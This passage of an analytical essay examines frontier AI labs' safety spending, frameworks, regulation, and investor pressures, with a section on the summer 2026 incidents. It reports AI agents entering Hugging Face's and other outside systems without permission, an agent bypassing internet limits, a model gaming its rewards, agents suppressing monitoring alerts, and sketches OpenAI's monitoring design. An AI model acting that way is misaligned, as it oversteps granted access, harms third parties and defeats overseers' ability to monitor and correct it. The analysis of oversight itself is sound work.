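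The critic is mostly right about the promise. The 2024 footnote had weakened it, but a reader would still have expected Anthropic to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, except in unusual cases. From 2026, the policy called for stopping only in special circumstances. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is dangerous is still serious, and changing the policy openly was better than breaking it later. Its case would be stronger if the old policy had already forced a damaging delay, but by its own account, Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.

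In the threshold model, Anthropic had been the lab that would move first. It now waits for evidence about all its serious competitors before promising to match them. Labs have kept publishing frameworks, which costs little, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if other labs didn't, which could have cost it billions of dollars.

### The labs' own association

Anthropic says it will promote its industry-wide recommendations partly through industry groups. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum brings members' safety staff together and publishes guidance on testing and frameworks. OpenAI lists it as one source of advice on which risks to track. The Forum can spread good methods among its members, but it does not set how much each must spend on safety.

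Its founding companies and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. Anthropic alone spent $10 million on compute roughly every five hours in the first half of 2026. The fund may matter a good deal to a university team, but it is far too small to show that the labs have agreed to share the cost of safety.

### What the laws require

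Governments have since turned part of the practice into law. Anthropic says the frameworks helped inform these rules, and GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must write a framework, assess and reduce the risks of each such model, and report to the EU's AI Office, including about serious incidents, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators. The code also calls for managers to give the people responsible for safety enough staff, money and compute for the level of risk. This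 comes close to regulating safety spending, but the code sets no minimum. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act applies to both companies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company approaches outside assessment, but the law doesn't require the company to commission any. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks.

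New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

More recent legislation deals with audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's 2026 auditing legislation grew out of two 2025 bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. As first written, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. An audit can show that a lab has neglected its own framework, but a lab whose framework commits it to little could pass with a small safety team.

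The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no figure for safety spending, and a requirement to hold audits doesn't set one either. SB 53 also didn't stop Anthropic from loosening its voluntary policy in version 3.0, which appeared almost two months after the law took effect.

The largest labs now keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published an equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Having separate documents is convenient for companies operating under several laws, but it also lets a lab keep its more ambitious promises in the document that is easier to change.

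The maximum penalties differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. In the two-lab game, only the European fine looks large enough to change a lab's choice by itself, and a regulator would still have to prove a breach.

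### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's latest known policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and narrowed one of the tests for a highly capable model. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it constant, Anthropic would not count this as the required doubling, even though progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. The company reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. Two of the promises in the table depend on this test, as does the requirement for outside review of Risk Reports, which becomes automatic only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

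OpenAI's framework came under more immediate strain. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that it required stronger safeguards.

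OpenAI then moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases.

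On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide capability limits that a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind rivals, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause that autumn. The proposal would apply the basic rule of a safety framework to every leading lab. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

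OpenAI didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

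## How the incidents of summer 2026 changed what labs spend and promise

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had, without permission, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. By the end of November, both companies had paused some of their training, expanded their monitoring and promised to give outsiders a closer look at their work. Neither published the full cost of these measures, but they described enough for rough estimates.

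### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed its workloads one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on August 18, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Its stated reasons were the incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

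OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The invented lab from the first section spends $6 billion a year on research compute, so two weeks of that compute costs about $230 million. A pause in reinforcement learning would affect only part of it, and the lab could use the idle chips for something else. The delay to the next model would probably matter more to the lab than the lost compute.

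The pauses probably delayed safety research too. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent got around limits on internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company paused its other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so shelving it meant giving up or postponing the sales that would have repaid the cost.

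### The 20 percent monitoring overhead

OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it, so the figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute. It is also unrelated to the 20 percent that the company pledged in 2023.

OpenAI's monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models, use tools. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model attempts each task many times. Since August 7, the monitoring has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training and inference with tools.

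Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The overhead varies widely between workloads, perhaps because some trigger the investigators more often.

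Suppose this rule covered $2 billion of the invented lab's $6 billion in research compute. Monitoring would cost another $400 million, raising safety compute from $600 million to $1 billion. If the total research budget stayed the same, safety's share would rise from 10 to nearly 17 percent. If the rule covered only $500 million, the share would rise to just under 12 percent. Working out a lab's safety spending therefore requires knowing the overhead and, more importantly, how much work the lab monitors.

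Unlike the 2023 pledge, this spending grows with the lab. If OpenAI doubles the compute it monitors, its spending on monitoring doubles too. It could reduce that spending by building more efficient monitors, but also by using weaker ones or exempting some work. An outsider who saw only the percentage couldn't tell which had happened.

OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the overhead of its new safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). Much of the monitored work is internal anyway, so the money has to come from OpenAI's other research or its investors.

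### Anthropic started before the incidents

Constantin reported on August 19 that when OpenAI announced its pauses, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after the July incidents. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor.

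Anthropic told Axios that it had used the pauses to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also describes the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfer does not appear to have been a response to the incidents, since Fortune (2026) dates its start to April and Anthropic confirms that most of the reassigned teams had finished by early summer.

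Anthropic's security team had decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running far more autonomous agents than the company could monitor. Some researchers moved from training to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work.

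At $1 million per person per year, the rate used for the invented lab, 150 engineers cost about $38 million for three months. That is around 0.4 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. The features the engineers would otherwise have built may have been worth more.

Anthropic also accepted delays in training that spring. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and restored those only once they were fixed. This work largely missed tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic had been willing to accept delays to address the risks it recognised, and the incidents drew its attention to one it had neglected.

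The cost of delaying Anthropic's new training run by more than a month is harder to estimate. The company's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it a month late would cost about $560 million in sales, or 15 times the estimate for the engineers. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totalling about $269 billion, largely regardless of how much compute it uses, so delaying the run wouldn't save much on chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that stronger safeguards can delay models and weaken its competitive position.

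### From a letter to a matching pledge

In June, before any lab had disclosed an incident, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the suggestion was sincere and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

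A much broader appeal followed in late July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that the signatories wanted rules that would protect their own companies, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The letter didn't commit any lab to spending money, but it showed managers that many of their own and their rivals' staff thought the industry should slow down.

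On September 12, Amodei turned part of this into a commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and that more capable agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. Similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, so he wanted every frontier lab to act as if this one had happened to it.

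Amodei proposed three steps. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models, data and staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

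In the repeated two-lab game, a lab profited from cutting safety spending only if it could hide the cut for at least five quarters. An embedded evaluator who reported every year would catch the cut in time to make it unprofitable, if the evaluator could see the budget.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He said pacing had been a major topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

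ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model. On this view, a lab can delay a model when it finds a problem without needing its rivals to do the same.

On September 29, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration thus supported outside checks but opposed making them binding. Each company now knew what the others had publicly accepted, but faced no penalty under the accord for ignoring its own commitments.

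### What OpenAI gave the evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded assessors. Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

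| | Promise in September | Agreements in November |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and records, depending on the topic |
| Conversations | Part of employee-like access | Limits on which staff assessors can speak to freely, and no access to the internal messaging system, Slack |
| Main task | Check safety practices and commitments, report incidents, assess training | Investigate specific technical questions |

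OpenAI described the assessors' access as deep and said they would see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It told NPR that nobody has standardised embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't already approved, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

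Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thought this access mattered because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a team is short of compute, as the Superalignment team was, would have reason to avoid a conversation that management knows about.

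Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms on his blog, thezvi. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

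METR has more freedom to set its own priorities, but only in studying the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. The two organisations had also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration,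 so other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

The critics are right about the pledge. A six-week study of alignment tests can be useful, but it doesn't provide the ongoing access an employee has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord requires much less than Altman had promised, so measuring the agreements against it makes it harder to see how far they fall short of his pledge.

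Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its incidents is more generous in one respect, because METR gets wide-ranging access and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. It too is temporary, running for eight weeks with an option to extend, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to better access. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and those two person-years would cost about $2 million at the invented lab's rate. The more serious drawbacks for OpenAI are the risk of leaks and the possibility that evaluators will find something embarrassing or expensive to fix.

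### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on the day the company announced its assessors. He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

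OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, both its own and independent ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri compared OpenAI with other labs, while Bonta based his case on the danger to the public and on what OpenAI had told people about its safety.

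California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could find many more violations if it counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. A court order to change them could force the company to maintain certain safeguards even if its competitors didn't.

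California has a lot to lose by driving AI companies away. AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI despite that risk, which makes the threat of lawsuits against other labs more credible.

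The suit may also discourage openness. Besides the 80 incidents, Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs could conclude that any failures they disclose will appear in a complaint against them. But staying quiet is also legally risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

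Critics of the July letter objected that the labs could stop the work themselves. Any single lab could, but an agreement among several to stop might break competition law.

American law treats some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, thinks the central issue is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output, coordinating prices or suppressing innovation. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could restrict both output and innovation.

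Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested in June. The labs could argue that slower development would protect the public, but this might not be enough, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

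An agreement to spend at least 10 percent of research compute on safety seems easier to defend, because each lab could still decide what to build and when. It would still raise costs and take chips from capability research. It could also hold safety spending down if the labs treated the minimum as a maximum, and the European carmakers' case shows that agreeing not to exceed a standard can be illegal. Joint research on better safety tests carries less risk, since every lab could use the results without promising to slow down.

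Labs have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, and opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. A Lawfare article proposes that the agencies reinstate the guidelines and update them to make clear that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason. That would help labs share research, but wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement on pace. In September, Amodei still described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support.

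This uncertainty can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed, because a company's lawyers may advise against the risk. Separate public pledges are legally safer because each lab decides for itself, but any lab can also drop its pledge alone. A law that applies to every lab would avoid both problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and pace frontier development.

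### What labs have paid for

The labs have already borne some of these costs, while other changes depend on their future conduct.

| Change | Position at the end of November 2026 | How it could fade |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses, delayed run, shelved model | Labs have borne the cost | They needn't do it again |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers | Most teams had met their security goals by early summer | Engineers return to products |
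| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | A continuing cost since August | Narrower coverage or weaker monitors |
| Embedded evaluators | First, limited engagements | Labs don't renew them |
| Outside audits under the accord | A voluntary promise | A signatory ignores it |
| Industry-wide limits on pace | Proposals | No government or group of labs adopts them |

OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a lasting increase in safety spending. The company also says it is "investing significantly more" so that it can intervene sooner when models misbehave, but it gives no amount or starting point, so outsiders can't check this.

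### What moved the labs

The shock of the incidents best explains the pauses. OpenAI stopped risky work as soon as it discovered the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic tightened its outside testing only after finding its own incidents. But the shock can't explain Anthropic's security work in April or its call for coordination in June. Worrying results from tests of Astra gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down in August.

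The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from that of the shock, because the letter appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Some signatories ran the labs, so the letter isn't evidence that employees forced reluctant managers to act. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, which suggests staff had limited power there.

Amodei thinks staff have more influence through recruitment. When new hires joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, rivals almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but this is a plausible way for a norm to spread. Recruitment pressure would work better for embedded evaluators, which a recruit can ask about in an interview, than for a share of compute that the recruit can't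 verify.

Fear of regulation explains the summer's pauses less well, because the White House opposed binding rules and California had not yet sued. It may have had more effect in the autumn. In October, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic. OpenAI announced its agreements with its assessors on the day California sued, but it had already been negotiating access, so the suit can't have prompted them. The earlier investigations could have encouraged OpenAI to finish the negotiations.

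Some critics see commercial interest behind the safety campaign. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that rules such as restrictions on open-source models would protect established companies from competition. This could help explain why a leading lab would ask for legislation, and it is a reason to examine the details of any bill the labs support. The argument doesn't explain why OpenAI would shelve a model while its competitors kept selling theirs. Anthropic's delayed training run is consistent with both commercial and safety motives, because better protection against theft serves both the company and the public.

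## What investors, insurers and customers ask for

Investors, insurers and customers can push a lab's safety spending up or down. An investor can attach conditions to funding, vote on how the company is run, or sell its shares. An insurer can charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it, and a customer can insist on safety tests before buying or choose a rival with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is the most informative case, because the company had to tell potential shareholders in writing how its mission might cost them money.

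### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if shareholders lost out in the near term. Anyone who bought shares after reading that warning would find it hard to claim they didn't expect Anthropic to delay a model.

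According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic's founders also call the company's mission a competitive advantage that attracts talented employees, and warn that drifting from it under competitive pressure could damage the company's culture. An investor who believes this has a financial reason to support safety spending, but only up to the amount needed to keep employees.

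Anthropic's safety positions can also bring it into conflict with the government. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, drawing on Politico, lists the risks Anthropic warned investors about: investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's tools in certain offensive operations.

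Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If an incident at one lab hurts both labs in the two-lab game, a careless rival would lower a lab's payoff by the same amount whether that lab spent high or low on safety. The lab would therefore have a reason to want rules for its rival, but no extra reason to spend more itself.

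These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Disclosure helps protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic had reason to mention costly safety decisions even if it didn't expect to make many.

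### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

| Group | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | Dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on the other directors and on shareholder proposals | Choose the trust's directors |
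| Other employees | Vote on a few specified matters through a special class of shares | Use those shares in ordinary votes |
| Holders of publicly traded shares | Cast up to 49.9% of votes on general matters | Outvote the founders |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders hold their 50.1 percent through a single share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders keep their special share until about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three.

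The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes Anthropic as having insulated itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. This may protect safety spending, because angry shareholders can't replace the board if the company holds a model back for six months. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, neither of whom is a founder.

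One critical view is that outside shareholders can't demand safety either. A columnist writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that they could do "nothing" if management proved unequal to the challenge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic acknowledges that its structure makes it harder for shareholders to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and founders may differ from those of shareholders.

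Both readings are correct about the votes. The structure protects the founders' freedom to raise or cut safety spending. The trust could resist a cut through its four directors, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. For now, the arrangement probably helps safety more than it hurts, because investors' main complaint about AI companies is that spending isn't producing returns fast enough. That could change if the founders' priorities change.

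Shareholders without enough votes can still sue a listed company under American securities law if it misled them about something important, which could include its safeguards. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its safety claims accurate, but also a reason to keep them vague.

### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were available. The shares were priced at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*. By November 24 they had fallen below $83, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

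The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes the gloom to doubts about returns on AI spending, political obstacles to data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, so safety doesn't appear to have caused the fall. Nvidia fell about 6 percent on the day after Anthropic's debut, and AMD more than 8 percent. Investors also wondered whether Anthropic could sustain a valuation of about 40 times its sales over the previous year. The heavy demand shows that many of them would accept having little say at a price of $83. It is weaker evidence of how much safety spending they would tolerate, because Anthropic hadn't told them how much it was spending.

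Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This goes further than the company's written policy, which makes no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak protections. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. Investors and employees can now hold the company to Amodei's promise or to the written policy, which is more detailed.

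Anthropic's commitments to suppliers may restrict it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts these commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, the next year's payments would slightly exceed revenue. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can afford to delay a model by several months in 2027. A long slowdown would be much harder to finance once the later payments fall due.

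Some of those suppliers are investors too. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. A chip company earns the same from a processor whether the lab uses it for safety or capability research, so it has little reason to object if the lab devotes a larger share of its resources to safety. It has more reason to object to a lasting slowdown in AI development, because labs would then order fewer chips.

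Share prices can also influence a company even when its shareholders can't outvote its founders. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, and most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If a safety delay lowers the share price, staff who hold shares lose money, including the researchers who asked for the delay.

### Votes at the larger technology companies

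Shareholders of several other AI developers have voted on proposals about AI, but none of the best-known proposals asked for a safety budget. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI misinformation. Similar proposals received about 17 percent of votes at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet in 2024, and about 10 percent of votes at Amazon supported a proposal for a board committee on AI.

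Some of these figures understate support among other shareholders because the founders hold so much voting power. Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so 17 percent overall means that more than two-fifths of the votes he didn't control supported the proposal. His majority also means that no proposal can pass there without his support.

Some large investors and their advisers have AI policies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said in 2023 that it expected boards to understand and oversee the AI their companies use. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, said in its 2025 guidelines that it might oppose directors if poor oversight of AI caused shareholders material harm. Such policies can get a board to create a committee or publish a report, but they don't set a level of spending.

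### Giving money away

Labs and their shareholders also make charitable commitments that are easy to confuse with safety spending. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 5 percent of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, all outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5 percent would be about $55 billion. That is roughly 150 times the earlier estimate of $360 million for Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026.

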